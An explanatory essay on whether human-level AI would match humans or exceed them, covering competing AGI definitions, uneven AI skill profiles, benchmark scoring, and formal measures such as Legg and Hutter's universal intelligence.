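# Would Human-Level AI Be Only as Capable as Humans?

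## What does "human-level AI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Human-level AI is a looser term for AI whose ability is defined by comparison with people. Definitions of both terms differ on how well the system must perform and which people it must match. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", so the earliest definition already allowed for machines well above human level.

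Many people picture AGI as a machine about as capable as a person. This picture combines three ideas that should be considered separately. The parity claim is that the first AGI would be about as capable as a human across the board. On the minimum reading, "human-level" means at least as good as humans at every task, so a human-level system could be far better at some of them. The ceiling claim is that AI progress will stop, or become much harder, near human ability.

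Each can be true without the others. Suppose a competent adult scores 100 on arithmetic, on translating contracts and on planning a wedding. If the first AGI scores 95, 105 and 97 on these tasks, and its successor a year later scores 400 on all three, then the parity claim is true, but the first AGI falls short of the minimum reading on two tasks and the ceiling claim is false. If the first AGI scores a million, 150 and 100, it satisfies the minimum reading but the parity claim is false, and so is the ceiling claim if its successors keep improving. If AI reaches 130, 90 and 60 and stays there for decades, the ceiling claim is about right, but the scores are too uneven for parity and two of them are too low for the minimum reading.

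A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce code. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of that training, in which developers fit the model to mostly human-written text. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or making moves in a game. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people.

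### The main definitions

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, described human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and noted that this definition leaves several questions open, including cost. Under the "any cost" variant, a machine that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. Under the "human cost" variant, it must also be as cheap as the person and usable in the same situations. The first variant matters for whether such a system might seize resources or cause destruction, and the second for its effects on wages and economic growth. A very expensive, very slow system could therefore match the quality of a person's work but be useless as a replacement for that person.

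On the same page, AI Impacts considered two standards for machines with uneven skills. The first, "competitive with a human", would let great strengths make up for missing skills. AI Impacts found this too hard to define, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that test a microscope might count as superhuman. It chose "at least as good as a human" at each skill, and accepted that the first such machine would be much better than a human at many of them. It also warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies.

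The expert surveys that AI Impacts runs set a stricter condition under a different name, "high-level machine intelligence". It exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. This definition excludes parity outright, because a machine exactly as good as a person at even one task would fail it. So when a newspaper takes a date for "human-level AI" from these surveys, the date belongs to a machine that beats human workers at everything and undercuts them on price. (Which workers, typical or outstanding, the wording leaves open.)

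*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast of those asked about high-level machine intelligence gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, moved that date to 2042, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). But both surveys also asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, rather than every task, and the 50% dates for that were 2116 and 2098. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suggest that question order or differing interpretations may have contributed. Whatever the cause, answers more than half a century apart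 to nearly the same question are poor evidence that the field agrees on one clear milestone.

The label's meaning also varies. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system could meet that definition and still do a large minority of jobs very badly.

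Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has produced definitions that sound closer to the popular picture. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with five levels of performance. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only adults who have the skill, so a Competent system has to write English as well as the median literate, fluent adult, and by the same rule it would have to program as well as the median programmer. A system has to meet a level's threshold only on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may fall below the median on some. Morris and colleagues expressly allow it to reach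 Expert or even Superhuman performance on others. A Competent AGI therefore need not satisfy the parity claim or the minimum reading.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, adapts the Competent level and defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. It describes such a system as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", which is as close to the parity claim as any serious definition comes. Its median is taken over all humans today, whereas Morris and colleagues count only people with the relevant skill. The difference is small for everyday conversation but enormous for reading an X-ray, which the median human cannot do at all. Genewein and colleagues do not accept parity, however. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because present models are already superhuman in many respects.

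Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at virtually all tasks. For Morris and colleagues, it has to outperform every individual person across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large expert organisations. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising the standard, and a group with unlimited technology could match an ASI by building one first. They add that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above experts in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

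### Compared with whom?

Much of the disagreement between these definitions comes down to the comparator, the person or group against whom the machine has to measure up. The usual candidates run from modest to extreme:

- The median adult. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, counts as human-level any AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would place a system somewhere in that sample's range on each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition.
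- The well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require AI to match or exceed such a person's versatility and proficiency. They rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know between them.
- The trained professional. In METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests AI systems, the term means AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, likewise looks to work: its AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.
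- The best living person in each field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.
- The organisation, as in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI.

The same system can pass the first of these tests and fail the last by a wide margin. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that people differ so much in upbringing, education and access to tools that "human" is not a definite standard, and that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" that cannot define anything. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but a much weaker one once someone specifies the people and the tasks. "Better than the median of these 500 adults at this test" is a definite statement, though the choice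 of sample and test conditions can change the result considerably.

### A scale of relative ability

For a given task and group of people, writers on AI safety rate machines on a finer scale than below, equal to or above human level. Board games illustrate this scale well because they have fixed rules and a winner.

| Step | Standing against the chosen people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that they cannot | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
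| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with an occasional surprising move | Computer chess in 1986 |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Plays as well as exceptionally able people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins, even against the best | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Computer chess around 2016, when teams of a human and a machine began to lose to machines alone |
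| Optimal | No better play is possible | Computer checkers in 2007 |

In everyday use, "human-level" corresponds to par-human, one of the seven steps. Whether a program is par-human depends on its opponent. The home computer that traded wins with a strong amateur in 1991 would have lost to a world champion. The steps also need not come in this order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. A program may also beat every master but occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong, making it superhuman but not efficient.

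A position on the scale describes how a system performs at a particular task. The parity claim is therefore strong, because the first AGI would have to be par-human at chess, translation, tax law and comforting a friend, all at the same time.

### What a definition cannot settle

Nearly all the definitions of AGI above set a minimum level of ability without limiting how far a system can exceed it. The first system to meet one of them might be just above the minimum on every task, or a thousand times above it on most tasks. To determine which, we need to know how engineers build AI and which abilities arrive last.

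Defining "AGI" as a system that is no worse than a person at any task and no better would make parity true by definition. But the definition might never apply to anything, since it would exclude any system that could do arithmetic as well as a pocket calculator. It would also leave open whether the first AI that can do everything people do will be an "AGI" in this narrow sense.

Scoring systems can implicitly include the same stipulation. Hendrycks and colleagues give up to ten points for each of ten abilities, and 100 points count as AGI. On their 2025 figures, the language model GPT-5 scored 57, with the full ten for mathematics and zero for long-term storage of new memories. The cap is sensible for a measure of breadth, because exceptional skill in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. But a system that matches an educated adult in mathematics gets the same ten points as one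 far better than any mathematician, so a total of 100 would be no evidence that a system is only as capable as humans.

Even when researchers are given the same definition of AGI, they disagree about whether it already exists. An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, says that of the 103 researchers who answered, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it was impossible. The sample is far too small to show what the field thinks, but it does show that published researchers read the same definition in very different ways.

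*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the relevant capabilities will not all emerge at the same time. It suggests that governments watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, rather than look for a single threshold for AGI. On this view, an AI system could be a national security concern even if its inability to fold clothes or drive a car kept it from counting as AGI.

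## Would an AI that matched people at everything be only human-level?

Katja Grace, who later led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, set out the standard argument against the parity claim in a short blog post, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). It has four steps:

1. An AI that can do everything people can do needs many separate skills.
2. These skills start from different levels and improve at different rates.
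3. The AI has the full set only when the slowest skill reaches human level.
4. By then the other skills have gone on improving, so they are well past human level.

Grace gave the example of arithmetic, at which a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any person. She concluded that the term misleads people, because it suggests a machine that competes with humans on an even footing. A machine at least as skilled as a human in every way would be "what we would usually think of as extremely superhuman".

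Step 4 depends on Grace's unstated assumption that skills keep improving after they reach human level. If the ceiling claim were true of every skill, the early ones would stop at human level while the others caught up, and the finished system would only match humans. Someone who accepts the ceiling claim can therefore reject Grace's conclusion, but they would have to explain why pocket calculators are already better than people at arithmetic.

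### A worked example

Suppose an AI has four skills, and a competent adult scores 100 on each. A skill that starts at level *L* and doubles every *d* years reaches *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years. The figures below are invented.

| Skill | Level at the start | Doubles every | Reaches 100 | Level in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 200 | 2 years | Before the start | 12,800 |
| Writing code | 50 | 1 year | Year 1 | 204,800 |
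| Interpreting images | 25 | 3 years | Year 6 | 400 |
| Learning on the job | 12.5 | 4 years | Year 12 | 100 |

In year 11 the system is still worse than a person at learning on the job (it scores about 84), so it fails the minimum reading. It passes a year later, when its score for writing code is 2,048 times the human score. A skill's lead depends on how many of its doubling times have passed since it reached 100, which is eleven for writing code and two for interpreting images. The system would be near parity in year 12 only if all four skills reached 100 within about one doubling time of that date, and developers have no particular reason to arrange this.

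The figures in the right-hand column depend on the choice of scale, because "level" has no natural unit. It is unclear what it would mean to interpret images four times as well as a person. If people label 95% of images correctly, no system can double that score. If we count doublings rather than points, the system's lead at writing code is eleven steps instead of a factor of 2,048. Changing the scale does not change which skills are above the human mark, or how long ago they passed it. So Grace's argument gives a good reason to expect most skills to be above human level when the last one reaches it. But we can't use it to estimate how far above they will be without a measure that is meaningful in its own right, such as errors per thousand cases or the share of people whom the system outperforms.

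### Why machines and people find different things hard

Machines and people find different things hard, so there is less reason to expect a machine's skills to all reach human level at about the same time. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could be superhuman at some tasks but struggle with others that seem basic, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He found that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took a great deal, as Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. His explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so people do these things without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and feels difficult because we are not very good at it.

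A machine's abilities also depend on how engineers build it, as arithmetic shows. A cheap chip multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled complex language tasks well but was unreliable at simple sums, even though it ran on hardware that does little except arithmetic. Connecting such a model to a calculator solves the problem. Grace's example therefore holds for an AI system with ordinary tools, but it did not hold for an early language model on its own.

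An AI's memory can be much better than a person's in some ways and much worse in others. According to Genewein and colleagues, current models have memorised large parts of the internet and can take in several books in seconds. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new information from recent experience. Most people can't recite a book after one reading, but they remember whom they met yesterday.

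Genewein and colleagues discuss a more general reason to expect different profiles, from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can process far more information in their heads than they can take in or express. Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to build deep models of the world and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can exchange data very quickly may not need such abstractions, and may never acquire them or may form quite different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether this is enough.

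AI's abilities are also uneven across tasks that look alike. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. How difficult a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. The experiment popularised the word "jagged" for this pattern.

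*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) looks for a cause of uneven ability in a task small enough to understand completely. A neural network was given a series of boards, each holding a set of records, and had to predict the category of the next board. The right answer depended on one of five sums calculated from the current board and on a mode carried over from earlier boards. Training on the prediction gave the network only a patchy ability to calculate the sums, which explained some, but not all, of its wrong predictions. In this toy case, learning to produce the right final answers left gaps in a skill those answers depended on. It is much harder to check whether this happens in large language models, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires.

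### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* is the most detailed attempt so far to compare an AI with a person one ability at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues took its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. Human graders score each ability out of ten and can use whatever tests are best at the time, so a developer can't reach the full 100 points by training a model on one fixed set of questions.

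| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
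| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores support the second step of Grace's argument. GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4, including seven for reasoning and six for mathematics, but none for memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Some of the gains came from new kinds of input, since the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not process images or sound at all. Even the unchanged scores hide some unevenness. Both models earned four of the six retrieval points available for producing ideas fluently, and neither earned any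 of the four for avoiding invented facts. (One test question asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.)

The profile is very unlike a person's. Someone who had full marks for mathematics and writing but could not remember a new address until the evening would have a neurological disorder, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the missing memory to amnesia. They describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks. Because of the ten-point cap, the scores show the narrowness but not the superior performance.

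Critics have focused on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. Its speed earns it nine points towards AGI, but Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also examines the use of an arithmetic mean, which lets a high score in one ability offset a low score in another. Other averages penalise low scores more heavily. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each scores zero for memory storage.

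Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system that scored 90 but had no memory storage would still be badly impaired, and that evaluators should publish the whole profile as well as the total. They also say that 100 points means mastering everything tested, not just having a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with using a list of abilities that psychologists drew up before anyone needed to judge AI. This stops a developer from choosing only abilities its system is good at. But people still have to choose the weights and adapt the tests to machines, and the method measures coverage of ten abilities rather than how well a system copes with new conditions.

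The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on their published scores for a frontier model. The score of 57 describes a model from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what the newest systems lack. The evidence of unevenness is more durable. Even if a system now scored ten in every area, progress since GPT-5 would have been uneven, with a gain of ten points for memory storage and none for mathematics.

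### The case for parity

The best argument that AI abilities might arrive together comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well in one kind of mental test tend to do well in others. A general factor, the single number that best summarises each person's scores, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. If the abilities of AI systems are linked at least as closely, they might all reach human level at about the same time.

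AI test scores correlate with each other more strongly than human test scores do. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of that 90% arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor still accounted for 77%.

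However, these correlations say nothing about where models stand against people. They show that the models which lead on one test tend to lead on another. Suppose a person scores 100 at both chess and cooking, and three successive AI models score 200, 300 and 400 at chess and 2, 3 and 4 at cooking. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is far above the person at chess and far below at cooking. The calculation even discards the information we would need to see this. Krakauer first converts each score into

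*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is a model's score on a benchmark, *m* is the average of all the models on that benchmark and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores spread. After this step every benchmark has an average of zero, whether the typical model is hopeless at it or better than any human.

A strong general factor does count against an extreme version of Grace's argument, in which each skill goes its own way. But skills can rise together at different rates. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about nine percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by about 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. Both tests contribute almost equally to the general factor. (A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so the exact ratio means little.)

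The link may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The second figure rests on only four models, and Krakauer treats results from such small samples as provisional. The choice of tests is a larger problem. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same underlying thing, which would make AI abilities look more tightly linked than they are. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), partly because AGI should also show up in tests of spatial ability.

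GPT-5's profile counts heavily against another argument for parity, that models trained on human work might inherit a human-like set of strengths and weaknesses. Its highest scores were for knowledge, writing and mathematics, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to the vast amount of training data in those areas. Human data seems to have shaped the model's abilities according to how much people have written about each subject, rather than in the proportions found in people. Training on memoirs, for example, does not give a model a lasting memory of its own.

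The most persuasive argument for parity concerns jobs rather than skills. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power however good the other parts are. In the worked example, if a job needs all four skills and the weakest one limits performance, the AI in year 12 does the job at level 100, the same as a person, despite its level of 204,800 for writing code. The AI could then perform only as well as people at work even though it is better than them at nearly all the skills.

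This argument is strong where the slow skill is essential and the AI cannot work around it. But it doesn't establish parity in every job, because other jobs need only the fast skills. Even if the weakest skill a job requires determines performance, the same AI would be at level 12,800 in a job that required only recalling facts and writing code. Parity would be brief even in the first job, because by year 16 the AI's ability to learn on the job would have doubled, and its performance would double with it.

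### Is the profile becoming smoother?

Morris and colleagues, whose work on jaggedness the Google DeepMind report on superintelligence cites, propose a way to measure how uneven an AI's abilities are relative to people's. For each task, they take the AI's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. An AI at +1 is one standard deviation above the average person. They cap the results at a limit such as +3 and −3 so that one extreme result does not dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. An AI equally good at everything, relative to people, would have an index of 0, whether it was far below them, level with them or far above.

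They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, or +1.99 | 14.25, or +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, or −1.02 | 75%, or +0.47 |
| Average of the two | | +0.49 | +1.38 |
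| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The later model's scores are more even across the two tests, but their average is further from the human average. The older model averaged only half a standard deviation above people because its weakness on one test nearly cancelled out its strength on the other. The later model scored above the human average on both.

Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and it isn't enough to establish a trend. It covers only two tasks, and the tests use different groups of people. The students who sit the AIME are far better at mathematics than the general public. Gemini 3 Pro had also already scored 14.25 out of 15 on the AIME, so its mathematics result could hardly rise, and any progress on the puzzles would make the profile look smoother. The cap at +3 likewise hides how far a strength exceeds human level.

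Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last. They acknowledge the alternative view that it is temporary, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could improve its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses. That would still not bring the AI to parity with humans. It would remove its weaknesses by raising its worst skills towards its best, so if its best were already superhuman, all its skills would become superhuman.

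### The same job with different strengths

People and machines can reach the same result in different ways. Chess programs of the 1990s beat grandmasters by examining millions of positions for each move. They judged individual positions less well than grandmasters did, but their searching more than made up for it. Anyone waiting for a program with a grandmaster's intuition would have missed when programs began to win. A different method may also leave weaknesses, as players later discovered in Go programs that could beat champions.

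Language models also rely on substitutes, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions." A model with no long-term storage can keep a whole set of documents in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A model that invents facts can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues object that these methods hide the underlying weakness and create a brittle illusion of general ability. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

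Whether a lack of long-term memory matters depends on the job. A model may not need it to spend an hour on a contract that fits in its context window, but probably does need it to manage the same client for a year. However, an unreliable substitute for a missing ability is less useful than its average performance suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that an AI with excellent average accuracy can still be hard to use productively if its users cannot tell which answers are bad.

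An AI may therefore replace people at a job before it has all their skills. Morris and colleagues think this could happen in particular sectors well before AI reached expert level at everything. The AI's strengths would have to match the work, and its weakest abilities would have to be good enough, perhaps around the level of the median skilled adult. They suggest that systems with very uneven abilities are more likely to assist workers than replace them, because people remain valuable where the AI is weak. Systems with more even abilities might have little effect on employment until they became cheaper than workers, and then replace them quickly. These are hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues present no employment data to test them.

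This applies to AI research itself. Earlier work that Morris and colleagues cite suggests that the slowest part of machine-learning research is the engineering needed to run experiments. A model excellent at programming but poor at coming up with research questions could still speed up the work considerably if people supplied the questions. Its poor ideas would become the main obstacle only once engineering was no longer the slowest part.

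For the same reason, an AI might never pass through a stage that anyone would recognise as human-level. A commenter on the forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggests that superintelligence might come from systems that are always obviously worse than people in some respects and better in others. In the worked example, if the ability to learn on the job stopped improving at 50, the AI would never meet the minimum reading, even if it became thousands of times better than a person at writing code.

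## Can ability be ranked without choosing tasks and environments?

Suppose that two AI agents each work in three environments. An environment is everything a system acts in and on during a task, including the rules, the inputs, the opponents and the feedback. The agents get these results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
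| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

To rank the agents overall, we have to decide how much weight to give each environment. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.50, but weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 put B ahead, 0.66 to 0.34. A leads by 0.5 in the first environment, ties in the second and trails by 0.7 in the third, so A ranks higher overall whenever the first weight is more than 1.4 times the third.

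Weighting the environments equally puts B ahead, by 0.57 to 0.50, but equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the tester divides the world into environments. Suppose environment 1 is a board game, and a tester adds two minor variants of it on which each agent scores the same as on the original. With five environments, equal weights put A ahead by 0.66 to 0.50.

Some rankings need no weights. We could compare each agent's worst result, which puts B ahead by 0.4 to 0.1. But as *The Relativity of AGI* points out, one extra task can ruin a worst-case ranking, because if both agents score zero on it, they tie whatever else they can do. We could instead rank one agent above another only if it dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but an agent that scored 0.95, 0.6 and 0.85 would dominate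 both, and no positive weights could put it behind them. Bennett (2025) uses a similar rule in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, where one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more.

On the minimum reading, "human-level" means at least as good as people at every task, which is close to a claim of dominance. That claim depends on which tasks are listed, but not on their weights. Whether an AI is about as capable as a human *overall* also depends on the weights. If A were a machine and B a person, their overall scores would be equal only if the first weight were exactly 1.4 times the third.

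### Counting every possible problem equally

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to weight every possible problem equally. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that this makes all search methods equally good, a result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

Take a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each option a score, and a search method tries options one at a time, never the same one twice, choosing the next in light of the scores so far. After *m* tries it has a list of *m* scores, *d*. For any two methods *a* and *b*, and any list *d*,

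Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. Averaged over all problems, the two methods are equally likely to have found any given list of scores. So no measure of success based on those scores can favour either, and neither is better than choosing at random. Related theorems apply to learning from examples. Averaged uniformly over all possible functions, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases it has not seen.

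Whether one weather forecaster is better than another can depend on the weather they face. Suppose one always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and the other always predicts the opposite. If all 1,024 possible ten-day sequences of sun and rain count equally, each forecaster is right about the tenth day half the time, because every nine-day record has one sunny continuation and one rainy one. But in a real town the first forecaster usually does better, because weather tends to persist.

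A uniform average describes a world in which past observations don't help predict the future, whereas in our world they do. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid with black and white squares, and nearly all of them look like television static. A vision test that counted them equally would contain almost no faces, letters or trees. The AI researcher François Chollet noted in 2019 that the tasks that matter in our universe do not follow the theorem's uniform distribution, in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy (2020) in *Human ≠ AGI*. Yampolskiy also quotes Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks do well partly because physical data tend to have simplifying features such as symmetry and locality.

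The theorem therefore allows one system to be better than another at every task anyone ever faces, as long as it does worse on other problems, which may be nothing but noise. Yampolskiy understates the theorem's scope when he suggests that an AI could escape it by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. A collection of algorithms with a rule for choosing among them is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

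### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

If equal weights are useless, perhaps there is a principled way to set unequal ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known method in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
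- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
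- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that needs 20 bits counts 1,024 times less than one that needs 10.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If they are biased, a better agent notices the bias after a while and changes its guess.

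Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Test designers count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

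No computer can calculate Υ exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require solving the halting problem. That means determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which is provably impossible. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Υ ranks simple adaptive agents sensibly but cannot evaluate real systems directly. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is also impossible to compute.

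The weights also favour very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which in most programming languages is too short to specify the rules of chess, let alone the work of a tax lawyer. We could therefore infer little from an agent's score about its performance at either.

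### Why the reference machine matters

The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. The rules of chess might take thousands of bits in one language but only a single short command in another whose designer built them in.

Legg and Hutter's original answer, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, was to fix one machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing machines alters complexities by at most a constant. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, no environment's complexity rises by more than 100 bits, which is negligible for a program a million bits long. But the weights in Υ are powers of two, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

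*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. It proves that for any computable policy, even always doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. On that machine, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives it reward again once it departs from the policy. Because the program is so short, this environment gets most of the weight. The paper also proves that for any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores almost zero and other agents score almost one, because the dominant environment permanently punishes AIXI's first move.

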